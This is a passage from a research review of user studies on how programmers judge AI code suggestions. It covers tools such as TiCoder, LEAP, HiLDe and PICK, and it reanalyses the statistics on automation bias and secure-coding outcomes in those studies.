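| Lang 22 | 24 (0) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

On average the plain list helped only a little, but it helped a lot with some bugs and did a lot of harm with others. For Chart 9, nearly all the patches changed the faulty code, so people could see where to look. For Lang 14, the patches were all wrong but contained part of the right answer. The 24 patches for Lang 22 contained meaningless code, and the success rate fell from ten out of ten to five. With InPaFer, people did well on all four bugs, including the two for which they had to reject every candidate. They also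 took 28% less time than people with the plain list.

The questions may not explain the whole difference, because InPaFer also showed which lines ran before and after each patch, and its users had practised on another bug beforehand. Like the IBM experiment, this one scored the final code, not decisions to accept a patch. Still, a gap of 39 to 28 is large, and few other experiments include sets in which every candidate is wrong.

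### When the candidates are nearly alike

InPaFer did less well in a later experiment, reported in *Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They gave 28 programmers three bugs each, one with a plain list of patches, one with InPaFer and one with their own tool, iFix. iFix groups similar patches and shows side by side the values that variables take under each patch. The correct patch was always among the candidates, and 20 of the 28 programmers found it with the plain list, 26 with InPaFer and all 28 with iFix. But InPaFer saved almost no time, averaging 11.1 minutes against 11.8 for the list, while iFix averaged 7.5.

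Wang and colleagues attribute this to the patches. Liang and colleagues had pooled patches from 13 repair tools, and these patches differed in obvious ways. The patches in the newer study all came from one machine-learning tool, and many differed only in a detail of one expression. InPaFer's three kinds of question could not distinguish them, and an average of 8.5 patches per bug remained after people had answered every question. Candidates from a single language model are likely to pose the same problem, so a fixed set of questions will often not cover the differences between them.

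People also have to be able to answer the questions. It is easy to see whether an author's initials are missing, but much harder to tell what value a variable should have halfway through a calculation. Five of the 28 programmers ran a debugger to work out their answers to InPaFer's questions. A wrong answer may remove the correct patch.

Even people who had noticed the correct patch often kept looking. With the plain list, 21 of the 28 went on to compare it with other candidates, as did 16 with InPaFer, for an average of 3.4 minutes. Alternatives can therefore make people doubt a right answer as well as a wrong one. Here the doubt mostly slowed people down, but a programmer in a hurry might have switched to a worse patch. In a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 72% of developers did not want to review more than five patches.

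Programming by example works in small, specialised languages, where a system can keep track of every program that fits the examples. A language model supplies only a sample of programs, so a tool cannot prompt the user about a possibility that no candidate in the sample contains. Mayer and colleagues could look in the user's own file for places where candidate programs gave different results, but a newly written function may come with no data. A tool then has to generate inputs on which the candidates differ, as later systems do when they prompt programmers to approve or reject tests.

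## Comparing candidates by running them: live values and tests

Programmers can run two functions to see whether they behave differently. With five suggestions this is tedious, because they have to insert each one, decide which values to print, add the print statements and match the output to the code. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, 2023) built an editor that automates these steps and tested whether people judge suggestions better with it.

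### Five suggestions with and without live values

The LEAP editor lists five AI suggestions in a panel. When the programmer clicks on one, LEAP inserts it into the file and immediately displays the values of the variables beside each line. The researchers randomly assigned 17 people, 15 of them students, to two groups that both saw five suggestions. Eight people had the live values, and nine used the same editor without them and ran the code by hand.

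Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks. Everyone got the same suggestions and could edit them or write their own code. In the first task, named Pandas after a Python library for handling tables, they had to calculate statistics on the weights and heights of small, medium and large dogs, filling in missing values with the average for that size. Two of the five suggestions were correct. In the second, Bigram, they had to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string, or the alphabetically first pair if several tied. None of the suggestions was correct. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Live Exploration of AI-Generated Programs* (2023), four of them failed only when there was a tie.

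| | Live values (8 people) | No live values (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram: correct code | 5 | 4 |
| Bigram: wrong code submitted | 0 | 3 |
| Bigram: ran out of time | 3 | 2 |
| Pandas: ran out of time while still checking | 0 | 3 |
| Bigram: median time in suggestion panel | 24.7% | 36.6% |
| Pandas: median time in suggestion panel | 14.1% | 30.5% |

The three people who submitted wrong code for Bigram all accepted a suggestion that ignored the rule about ties. One never ran it. The other two ran only that suggestion, so they did not discover that others gave different answers for the same string. One of these two also relied on a code comment that wrongly described ties as being resolved alphabetically. Alternatives should help in this situation because the suggestions handled ties differently, but the programmers had to run a second suggestion to find that out.

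On the Pandas task, the participants who failed tried to compare the suggestions. One participant ran several but saw output from only one, because the others printed nothing. Another added a print statement to each, ran them all, and then forgot which ones had looked promising. Ferdowsi and colleagues classify these cases as underreliance, although the participants ran out of time before deciding, rather than rejecting a correct suggestion.

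Live values made the Pandas task easier. Participants spent less of their time reading the suggestion panel (p = .02) and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration on NASA-TLX. Everyone with live values rated their frustration at 2 out of 7 or lower, while everyone without them rated it at 3 or higher. On the Bigram task, neither reading time (p = .14) nor workload differed significantly. Participants could see from live values that a suggestion was wrong, but they still had to repair it, and three of the eight were still trying when time ran out.

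### How far 17 people can take us

If live values made no difference, the chance that all three wrong submissions on Bigram would come from the group of nine is

$$\frac{9}{17} \times \frac{8}{16} \times \frac{7}{15} \approx .12$$

The two-sided p-value, which also counts the equally lopsided result in the other direction, is .21. The Pandas task has the same counts, 3 of 9 against 0 of 8, so neither task alone shows a significant difference. Zero failures among eight people is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 37%.

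The evidence looks stronger with the tasks combined. The published paper reports six failures to judge the suggestions, all without live values. One person failed on both tasks, so five people account for the six failures. The earlier version compared people's stated confidence with whether their code worked, and counted six people who misjudged it at least once, again all without live values. Fisher's exact test gives p = .03 for 5 of 9 people without live values against 0 of 8 with them, and about .01 for 6 of 9 against 0 of 8. Both p-values were calculated for this report from the papers' counts. They deserve some suspicion, because combining the tasks treats trusting bad code and failing to reach a decision as the same problem, and because combining them is more tempting after seeing the results.

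The study's more solid finding is that three of nine people without live values accepted wrong code even though they saw five suggestions. We can't tell whether more of them would have done so with a single suggestion, because nobody in the experiment received just one.

Five of the eight participants who had live values discovered the Bigram problem when they saw from the intermediate values that several pairs had the same count. They could have noticed this with one suggestion, so live values did not work mainly by helping people compare candidates. Two participants did say that live values helped them choose between suggestions, but an editor that showed a single suggestion with its values might have prevented the same mistakes.

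### Grouping candidates by what they do

Four of the nine people without live values found the suggestions hard to tell apart, and one called them "all almost the same thing", even though the researchers had picked suggestions they considered sufficiently distinct. Two pieces of code can look alike but behave differently, or the reverse, so a tool that compares the text of candidates may highlight the wrong differences.

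Instead, a tool can run every candidate on the same inputs. If $s_i$ is a candidate and $x_1, \ldots, x_D$ are the inputs, the tool records

$$f_i = [s_i(x_1), \ldots, s_i(x_D)]$$

and puts candidates with identical records in the same group. *Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which also records the type of error if a candidate crashes. The programmer could then look at two or three behaviours instead of five programs.

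The Bigram task shows what such a comparison can reveal. Suppose one candidate resolves ties by returning the first of the tied pairs to appear in the string, and another returns the last. Running them on two short strings gives these results:

| Rule for ties | "agtcagtc" | "tcagtcag" |
|---|---|---|
| First to appear | ag | tc |
| Last to appear | tc | ag |
| Alphabetically first (correct) | ag | ag |

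Even if the tool has only the two wrong candidates, the difference between their outputs draws attention to ties, as long as the inputs include one. Each wrong candidate gives the right answer for one of the strings, so a programmer who tests one candidate on one string may see nothing wrong.

Some systems use the groups without asking the programmer. The one in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) returns a program from the largest group if that group contains at least a set share of the candidates, and otherwise returns nothing. With five candidates and a 60% threshold, at least three would have to agree. This treats agreement as a sign of correctness, so the system can return a program with an error that enough candidates share. The alternative is to ask the programmer about an input on which the groups differ.

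### TiCoder asks the programmer about a test

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), developed a system called TiCoder that does this. The programmer describes a function, and a language model writes a set of candidate functions and a set of tests. Each test states what the function should return for a certain input. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and gives each test a score:

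$$\text{score} = \frac{\min(\text{number passing}, \text{number failing})}{\max(\text{number passing}, \text{number failing})}$$

A test that splits the candidates in half scores 1, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. TiCoder shows the programmer the test with the highest score. It drops the candidates that fail the test if the programmer approves it as correct, and those that pass if the programmer rejects it. If the programmer answers that the function's behaviour is undefined for that input, TiCoder keeps all the candidates. After a few rounds, it returns the remaining candidates and the approved tests.

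Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". Of three candidates, one is correct. The other two also accept three groups, as in "aa_bb_cc", and one of them accepts a capital letter at the start as well. A test that the function accepts "aa_bb_cc" passes on the two incorrect candidates and fails on the correct one, so it scores 1/2. When the programmer rejects this test, only the correct candidate is left, and the programmer has not had to read any of the three.

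Fakhoury and colleagues tested two versions of TiCoder with 15 programmers from industry and academia. In one version, participants approved or rejected two tests. In the other, they saw only the test inputs and supplied the correct outputs. The control condition had no tests. Each person did three short tasks, one in each condition, and could run the code but not edit it.

Each task had five suggestions, one correct and four wrong, and these were the same in every condition. The control condition showed all five, while people who answered the tests correctly saw only the three or four that remained. Participants had to say whether any suggestion was correct and, if so, which one.

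| | Five suggestions, no tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Workload (of 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

People were significantly more likely to decide correctly when they approved or rejected tests than in the control condition (p = .001), but not when they supplied the outputs. Workload was significantly lower with both versions, but time did not differ significantly. *Intent Formalization* (2026) says developers evaluated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder, but this is true only of the version in which they approved or rejected tests. The averages seem to correspond to 6 of 15, 11 of 13 and 11 of 17 decisions being correct, so the conditions were probably less evenly balanced than the researchers intended.

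In the control condition, people who had five suggestions, permission to run them and up to 15 minutes found the right one less than half the time. As in the LEAP study, some tested only the suggestions that looked right to them at first. On the underscore task, the three people who failed in this condition each chose a different wrong suggestion.

Having fewer suggestions can explain only a little of the improvement, because a random choice is right 20% of the time with five suggestions, 25% with four and 33% with three. The tests also gave participants examples that helped them understand the task. In the control condition, one person was unsure what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was and had to invent an example before they could state the question clearly. A single suggestion with two good tests might therefore have helped too, but the experiment did not include that condition.

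### Wrong answers and missing questions

With TiCoder, people judge tests instead of code, and they can misjudge those too. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw a test stating that the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] was 0 correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 0 and half said 3.

The proposed answer may therefore have guided people to the right decision. If the test had given the answer as 3, some might have wrongly approved it, as Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge. Automation bias would then have affected their judgment of the test instead of the code. Everyone rejected both tests for the underscore task, which were wrong, and this is some evidence that people weren't simply approving whatever they were shown. But at least one of these tests was easy to reject, because it stated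 that the function should accept "Hello_world", which starts with a capital letter.

One wrong answer removes every correct candidate. The programmer can then succeed only by rejecting all the remaining candidates, even though the process was supposed to have filtered out the bad ones. Every original set in the study included a correct suggestion, so the study provides little evidence on how often people would reject them all.

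Like other tools that prompt users about differences between candidates, TiCoder is bad at exposing an error that all the candidates share. It gives a score of 0 to a test that would reveal the error, so it prompts the user about that test last, if at all.

Fakhoury and colleagues also used each problem's reference solution to answer the questions, simulating a programmer who never makes a mistake. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, the top-ranked program from GPT-4-32k was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one and 84% after five. CodeGen-6B, a much weaker model, rose from 15% to 29% after one question and 54% after five. Most of GPT-4's improvement came from the first question, and current models have even less to gain on problems this simple.

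### Newer tools

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) compares reading candidates with judging examples of their behaviour. The paper's tool, PICK, works with three specialised notations: regular expressions (patterns for matching text), access-control policies, and linear temporal logic (which describes how a system should behave over time). A language model typically supplies about four candidates, and PICK finds cases on which they differ for the user to accept or reject. In one example, a user who wants a pattern for Unix file paths accepts "/a/a", "../a/" and "/a" and rejects "//", which leaves one of the four candidates.

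PICK tolerates mistakes better than TiCoder because it drops a candidate only after two of the user's answers contradict it. In early trials, where one contradiction was enough, many participants eliminated every candidate. PICK also requires positive evidence, so a candidate cannot win just because the user has rejected the others. If no candidate survives, the user learns that either the request was unclear, an answer was mistaken, or the model never produced what they wanted.

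In controlled experiments, Prasad and colleagues found that people were significantly more accurate with PICK than when they inspected the candidates directly, for both regular expressions and access-control policies. With temporal logic, novices using PICK did as well as people with training in the notation. This is good evidence that the way a tool presents candidates matters. However, PICK has to calculate exactly where two candidates differ, which no tool can do for Python programs in general. TiCoder instead depends on the language model happening to write a test that separates them.

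People may also find it easier to answer a general question than to work out the result for a particular input. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that groups programs by behaviour and turns the groups into multiple-choice answers. If a table contains several rows for the same user, for instance, the question might be whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one for each original row. Socrates searches for questions that are easy to understand and that rule out many programs whatever the answer. If a question splits twelve programs into three groups of four, any answer eliminates eight.

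Users answered these questions 38% more accurately than they labelled individual examples. Socrates also found the intended program in every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of them. The tasks covered tables, structured data files, image editing and image search, where Socrates can precisely analyse what each program does. Like the questions in the study by Mayer and colleagues, these tasks are very different from the open-ended work programmers now give to coding agents.

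For such work, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, tried a tool that asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design before there is any code. For example, it might ask whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. The tool, Aporia, uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to ask the questions. It keeps a list of the answers, writes tests for each one and then has the agent write the program. Because Aporia does not compare candidates, it can ask about a possibility that no candidate would have contained. But it can also miss an important question that a disagreement between candidates might have revealed.

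Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one task and ordinary Claude Code for another. Afterwards, they described what their program did without looking at the code, and Kasibatla and colleagues compared the descriptions with the code. When programmers used Claude Code alone, an average of 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% when they used Aporia. Workload was about the same. The study measured whether people understood their program, not whether they accepted or rejected suggestions correctly, but it is hard to judge a program when you are wrong about what it does.

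The tests helped less than the researchers had hoped. Eleven of the 14 participants said they did not always engage with the tests, whichever assistant had written them, and most relied on trying the website by hand. They found the short list of decisions more useful. Even the yes-or-no questions did not always make people think, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some.

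## Whole completions against options at key points: the HiLDe security study

Tests and questions save programmers from reading several programs in full. Another way is to show them one program and mark the few places where the model could have written something else. Anaya González and colleagues built HiLDe ("Human-in-the-Loop Decoding") to offer these local alternatives, and compared it with an assistant that offers whole completions.

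### How HiLDe finds the choices that matter

HiLDe is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer asks it to complete a function, it works in five steps:

1. A language model writes a completion. At each token, HiLDe also records the other tokens that the model considered likely.
2. For each of these other tokens, the same model writes a preview of how the rest of the line would look.
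3. A second, smaller model compares each preview with the original. It explains the difference, labels it significant, minor or incorrect, and rates its importance from 0 to 1.
4. HiLDe highlights the tokens where the choice seems most important.
5. The programmer can open a highlighted token, read the previews and explanations, and pick one. The first model then rewrites the code from that point on.

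Suppose the programmer is writing a function that registers a new user, and the model scrambles the password with the unsuitable SHA-256. HiLDe highlights the name of the function and offers four other options, listed in Anaya González and colleagues' preprint:

| Option | Short explanation |
|---|---|
| md5 | Less secure hashing algorithm |
| pbkdf2_hmac | Stronger password hashing |
| hash | Invalid function |
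| scrypt | Memory-hard password hashing |

"Memory-hard" means that each guess at a password uses a lot of memory, which makes it hard for an attacker to make billions of guesses. If the programmer picks scrypt, the new line still has a problem because it uses a fixed salt. A salt is a value that the function mixes with the password, and it should be random so that two users with the same password get different results. HiLDe highlights the salt too and offers random bytes instead.

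Deciding what to highlight is the hardest part. The obvious measure is the model's uncertainty at each token, or entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is high when several tokens are about equally likely and close to zero when the model is nearly certain of one. But a model can be torn between two names for a variable, which makes no difference to the program, and nearly certain of a popular but unsafe function. HiLDe therefore adjusts the probabilities of the alternatives according to their importance before it calculates the entropy. The paper doesn't give the exact formula, but suppose the tool multiplied the probability of each alternative by ten times its importance and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%:

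| Choice | Probabilities | Entropy | Importance | Adjusted probabilities | Adjusted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name: "result" or "output" | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 91%, 9% | 0.44 |
| Hash function: SHA-256 or scrypt | 95%, 5% | 0.29 | 1 | 66%, 34% | 0.93 |

By ordinary entropy, the variable name would get the highlight. After the adjustment, the hash function does.

Local alternatives can also cover more possibilities than a short list of programs. If a completion contains four important choices with three options each, there are 81 possible versions. Five whole completions show at most five of them, while four menus, one for each choice, show every option. If scrypt has a probability of 5%, five random samples would include it less than a quarter of the time, but a menu of the most likely tokens could list it every time.

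Changing one token can change everything after it, which confused people in early trials. HiLDe therefore generates ten new continuations and keeps the one most similar to the original code. Even so, it sometimes overwrote choices that participants in the study had already made. Most of them made the choices again, but some found this too much work and left the code as it was.

### An experiment with alternatives in both conditions

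Sixteen of the 18 participants were students and two were professional software engineers. All used AI assistants at least a few times a week, but they rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5 on average. Each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with a baseline assistant, with 15 minutes per task. Half started with HiLDe and half with the baseline.

The baseline was a copy of GitHub Copilot's code completion that used the same model as HiLDe. With the baseline, participants could look through up to five whole completions per request, one at a time, and keep one. The study therefore compares two ways of showing alternatives and has no single-suggestion condition. If HiLDe users wrote safer code, that wouldn't show that several suggestions are better than one.

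In one Python task, participants had to store a hashed password and a cryptographic key in a database, and in the other, they had to open a file only if it was inside a permitted folder. The two C tasks were to write random numbers to a file and to store a name typed by the user. Anaya González and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and prompts likely to make the model write vulnerable code. They asked participants to submit code they would be comfortable adding to a public repository, but did not ask them to focus on security. Participants could search the web but not use other AI tools.

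Participants produced code that passed all the supplied tests in 70 of the 72 sessions. These tests checked only basic functionality, and a program can register users correctly even if it uses a weak hash. Running the candidates and comparing their output, as in the LEAP and TiCoder experiments, would often miss this kind of mistake.

### Safer code, but slower work

Two of the researchers independently counted the vulnerabilities in each solution against a prepared list, then agreed on a total. They also used the session logs to identify deliberate repairs, in which a participant steered the assistant away from vulnerable code instead of accepting code that was already safe.

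| | HiLDe | Whole completions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 | .01 |
| Share of the 42 deliberate repairs | 71% | 29% | |
| Seconds before accepting a completion | 76.2 | 35.6 | < .001 |
| Seconds per task | 515 | 396 | .053 |
| Mental demand (of 5) | 2.0 | 1.9 | .4 |
| Confidence in the solution (of 5) | 4.4 | 4.5 | .8 |
| Helpfulness of alternatives (of 5) | 3.9 | 4.0 | .6 |

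With HiLDe, participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code. The effect size (r = .53) is large by conventional standards, though with 18 people the true effect could be much smaller. The paper gives no unit for the times, but they must be in seconds for an average of 515 to fit within a 15-minute limit.

With the baseline, which showed whole completions, participants made 62% of their repairs by switching to a safer completion and the rest by asking for safer code in a prompt. That is only seven or eight repairs, but it shows that people can sometimes find a safer program in a list. With HiLDe, they made 91% of their repairs by picking one of the options.

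Participants rated the two kinds of alternatives as about equally helpful, and were equally confident in their solutions with both tools. Anaya González and colleagues argue that HiLDe brought people's confidence closer to the actual quality of their code, which is true only because the code was better. Participants were just as confident in the more vulnerable code they wrote with the baseline, so these ratings don't show that they had become better at judging their code. One participant who used the baseline first did want to lower their confidence rating for it after trying HiLDe.

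The trust result is unusable. According to the paper, participants trusted AI-generated code significantly more with HiLDe, but the printed averages are 3.39 for HiLDe and 3.72 for the baseline (p = .02), which would mean they trusted it less. Both the preprint and the published version contain this contradiction.

### How whole completions misled people

Every password solution written with the baseline was insecure. According to the logs, the baseline only suggested SHA-256 without a salt, so comparing the five completions carefully could not have helped. Participants would have had to know about safer functions already or look them up.

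Five of the 18 participants also gained false confidence from repetition, taking a pattern that kept appearing in the baseline's completions as a sign of correctness. One called it "standard procedure" and another "the only true way to do this". This is the clearest evidence from programmers that alternatives can strengthen automation bias. Anaya González and colleagues report that the mistake was less common with HiLDe, where some participants were puzzled that the model's most likely answer was not the safest. However, they identified these cases from remarks in recordings and interviews, and did not measure how often repetition led someone to accept code they would otherwise have rejected.

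Five participants found the completions too similar to help them discover other approaches. One said the logic was the same in a different format, and another picked the first completion almost every time. The study may have made this problem worse than it would be in an ordinary assistant, because the researchers set the model's temperature to 0 so that everyone would get the same output. At that setting, a model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should produce nearly identical code. The paper doesn't explain how the baseline produced five different completions, so it is hard to know how varied they were compared with Copilot's.

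More varied completions would not have prevented every insecure choice. In the task of storing a typed name, one participant looked through several baseline completions, including some secure ones, and still accepted code that used scanf. This function can write past the end of the memory set aside for the name if the programmer doesn't limit the length of the input. The participant vaguely remembered hearing that scanf was unsafe but decided that it didn't matter for the task, and the baseline didn't explain why the choice mattered. Another participant, using HiLDe, saw a highlight on scanf, opened the menu, read that fgets limits the number of characters, and switched to it.

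Seven participants had trouble deciding between the baseline's completions even when they understood the differences. One chose safe_load, a safer function for reading a file, but admitted not knowing what it did.

In the task with the permitted folder, many HiLDe users chose the suggested option abspath, which only partly fixed the problem. It stops someone from escaping the folder with a path such as "/safedir/../secrets", but it does not follow symbolic links (files that point to another location), so a link inside the folder could still lead outside it. No HiLDe user chose the function realpath, which would have solved this. One participant using the baseline fixed the whole problem after reading the documentation. An option with a reassuring explanation may lead people to stop looking once they have found something better than the original, even if it is still wrong.

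### Did the alternatives make the difference?

HiLDe differed from the baseline in at least three ways: it highlighted particular tokens, explained the options, and showed local alternatives instead of whole completions. Any of these could have produced the improvement. The explanations are an especially plausible cause because the researchers had tuned the prompt slightly towards security. From a label such as "less secure hashing algorithm", programmers can learn that security matters, which options are safer, and perhaps what the experiment is about. The baseline gave no hints like this. A single completion with the warning "SHA-256 is unsafe for passwords; use scrypt" might have worked just as well.

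This also makes it unclear whether participants were less prone to automation bias. Someone who picks scrypt because it is labelled as stronger may be relying on the second model as uncritically as they would have on the first. One participant said they knew what the unsafe option did but not what the safe one did. Following the labels works well when they are right, but the study did not test what people do when a label is wrong, for instance when a weaker function is labelled as stronger.

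The longer time before accepting a completion is weak evidence of critical thinking. HiLDe gave participants menus and explanations to read, and extra reading does not always improve judgment, as Kaufman and Murali found when they added comments to assertions. Participants may also have spent some of the time waiting, because HiLDe can make hundreds of model calls for one completion or change and took about ten times as long to respond as an ordinary assistant. Timing started when a completion arrived, but it is unclear from the paper whether it continued while HiLDe rewrote the code after a participant chose an option.

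The statistics on time also need some caution. For time per task, the t statistic of 1.97 and p-value of .053 imply about 70 degrees of freedom, so the test seems to have treated the 72 sessions as if 72 different people had completed them. Time before acceptance doubled, a large enough difference that it would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for repeated sessions by the same person.

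The deliberate repairs are better evidence because each one involved someone choosing to replace vulnerable code. But the study has no count of how often people replaced safe code with something worse or wasted time doubting it. Since the tasks were designed to produce vulnerable suggestions, there were few good ones to reject. The experiment therefore gives a rough indication that overreliance fell, but almost no information about underreliance.

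Three participants found HiLDe's highlights and menus overwhelming at times, and one said the extra possibilities got in the way of their own thinking. Several participants would use it for unfamiliar work but preferred the baseline when they wanted a quick answer.

### Highlighting without alternatives

An earlier experiment tested highlighting on its own. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 employees of a large technology company three short Python problems, each with one faulty completion from Codex. Each participant saw one completion with no highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. Each problem had the same completion in every condition.

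To predict the edits, the researchers had six other programmers fix each completion beforehand, and highlighted a token if at least four of them had changed it. They then set the threshold for the low-probability highlights so that the two methods marked almost the same amount of text, 203 and 205 characters across the three problems.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits | p (overall) |
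|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per problem (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | .002 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | .145 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | .009 |
| Workload (of 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | .228 |
| Usefulness of highlights (of 7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 | < .001 |

Participants with highlights on likely edits finished faster than those with highlights on low-probability tokens (p = .003), but their advantage over those with no highlights was only marginally significant (p = .066). The time limit probably hid part of the difference, since 70% of participants in each of the two slower conditions ran out of time, compared with 44% of those with highlights on likely edits. Highlighting low-probability tokens had no detectable benefit over showing no highlights.

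For example, on the problem of writing a number in base 7, Codex's program added an extra "0" to every answer, and deleting it was enough to pass the tests. The edit-based method highlighted only this "0". The probability-based method highlighted correct code such as "class", "if" and "return". A model often assigns a low probability to correct code at the start of a new statement, because a program could continue in many valid ways, and it can assign a high probability to a mistake. One participant ignored these highlights altogether because they were so frequent.

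People responded differently to the two kinds of highlight. They edited 65% of the tokens marked as likely edits, compared with 47% of the same tokens without highlights. For low-probability tokens, they edited 26% with highlights and 23% without. So highlighting code did not automatically make people distrust it. They mostly left sound code alone and changed more of the code that needed changing.

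Highlighting the likely edits also doesn't seem to have made participants less careful with the rest. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged with or without the highlights. This is encouraging because it looks as though participants doubted the faulty parts of a suggestion rather than all of it. But their edits weren't necessarily correct, and the improvement in tests passed was not significant.

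Highlights can also give false reassurance. Even without the extra "0", the base 7 program failed on one case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted this flawed version, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit-based highlights submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average. The groups are too small to establish a difference, but several participants said in interviews that they took a lack of highlights to mean the code was correct. No tool can highlight a line the model left out. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that programmers might transfer their automation bias from the code to the highlights, and the same could happen with HiLDe.

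This experiment suggests that HiLDe was right not to rely on raw probabilities, but it does not show how much the local alternatives contributed. When Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants a mock-up with alternative tokens, they reacted mostly negatively. Participants thought they could easily change single tokens themselves, and wanted explanations and alternatives for whole lines or blocks. HiLDe addresses these complaints by previewing the rest of the line, explaining the options and focusing on important choices. But no experiment has yet compared HiLDe with a version that keeps the highlights and explanations but removes the options.

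The edit-based highlights were also unusually accurate because the researchers had collected corrections to the same programs used in the experiment. A practical tool has to predict errors in code that nobody has corrected yet. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, trained small models to estimate the probability that each line of a generated program would need changing. They reached a Brier skill score of about 0.2, where 0 is no better than giving every line the average probability and 1 is perfect. Such predictions are informative but would produce far more false alarms and missed errors than the highlights in the experiment.

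### From completions to agents

No one appears to have replicated the HiLDe study. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool that also lets users replace a token and explore the resulting branch, but the tool is meant for analysing how models generate code.

HiLDe's developers have since turned to coding agents, where the choices are larger and harder to see. In *co-active ai-assisted programming*, Polikarpova (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to move data to a new database, approves its plan without much thought, and later finds an expensive query in the code. Menus for individual tokens would be impractical for a change that spans many files.

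Aporia, the group's tool for such work, presents programmers with yes-or-no questions about the design. Kasibatla and colleagues found that programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code alone, although counting decisions in an ordinary conversation involves some judgment. Nine participants said the questions raised issues they had not considered. As with HiLDe's highlights, the benefit depended on raising the right points, and four participants found some questions irrelevant.

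## What programmers do with alternatives in everyday tools

In most of the experiments so far, researchers showed several candidates to people who had a set task. In an ordinary editor, programmers often have to ask for alternatives, and they can ignore the ones they get. Researchers have studied this by watching people use GitHub Copilot and by logging choices in an editor extension that showed two completions at once.

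### When programmers open a list of suggestions

*Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2023) observed 20 programmers, 15 from universities and 5 from industry. Each worked with Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes on a task such as writing part of a chat program or solving a text puzzle, and talked through what they were doing. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds a theory from observations instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance.

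"Grounded Copilot: How Programmers Interact with Code-Generating Models" concludes that programmers use Copilot in two modes. In acceleration, they already know what they want to write, and Copilot saves them the typing. They begin a function call, see the rest of the line appear in grey, and accept it almost at once. In exploration, they do not know how to proceed and use Copilot to find an algorithm, an unfamiliar library function or a starting point. They write their request as a comment, read the answer more carefully and often look things up in the documentation. Participants switched between the two modes within one task.

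Copilot showed one suggestion at the cursor by default. Pressing Ctrl and Enter opened a separate pane with up to ten different suggestions. Fourteen of the 20 participants tended to open this pane when they were exploring, and three of them always preferred it to the single suggestion. During acceleration, the pane accounted for only 0.3% of the times participants prompted Copilot.

Alternatives that programmers must request therefore mostly reach those who are already unsure and reading carefully. They do not reach programmers who are accepting one line after another, which is when automation bias seems most likely to go unnoticed. These programmers can compare a suggestion with the code they were about to write, but Barke and colleagues found that such programmers judged suggestions by their general shape, looking for the function names or loops they expected. They could easily accept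 code that has the right shape but a wrong detail.

Participants used the pane for more than choosing a whole suggestion. Five copied only parts of one. For instance, one participant had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java and took that single line from a longer piece of code. Others used the pane like a search engine, or opened it because the suggestion at the cursor was not what they wanted. Because this last group was dissatisfied before seeing any alternatives, usage data from ordinary editors cannot show whether alternatives cause doubt.

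Some participants also used the pane to judge how confident Copilot was. One, who had never used Python's library for network connections, saw that several suggestions called the same method and accepted the first suggestion at the cursor. This participant reported being "pretty confident" because Copilot seemed to have seen the pattern often. Participants in the HiLDe study later made the same inference about insecure password code. Repetition is reasonable evidence that a method exists and that many programmers use it, but much weaker evidence that the method is right for the task.

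Five participants disliked the pane. It opened in a separate window, so they had to imagine how each suggestion would fit into their own file. Some had trouble finding meaningful differences between the suggestions, and one spent a long time skimming them before asking for a feature to highlight the differences. The order of the list mattered too. One participant assumed that Copilot had ranked the suggestions and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted. Another read the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. The HiLDe participant who nearly always picked the first completion had a stronger form of this habit.

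These observations come from a few people, without a control group. The researchers had also taught everyone to use the pane just before the task, so programmers at work may open it less often. Participants who had used Copilot before spent a smaller share of their time exploring than newcomers did, which suggests that demand for a list of suggestions may fall with experience.

### Two completions at once

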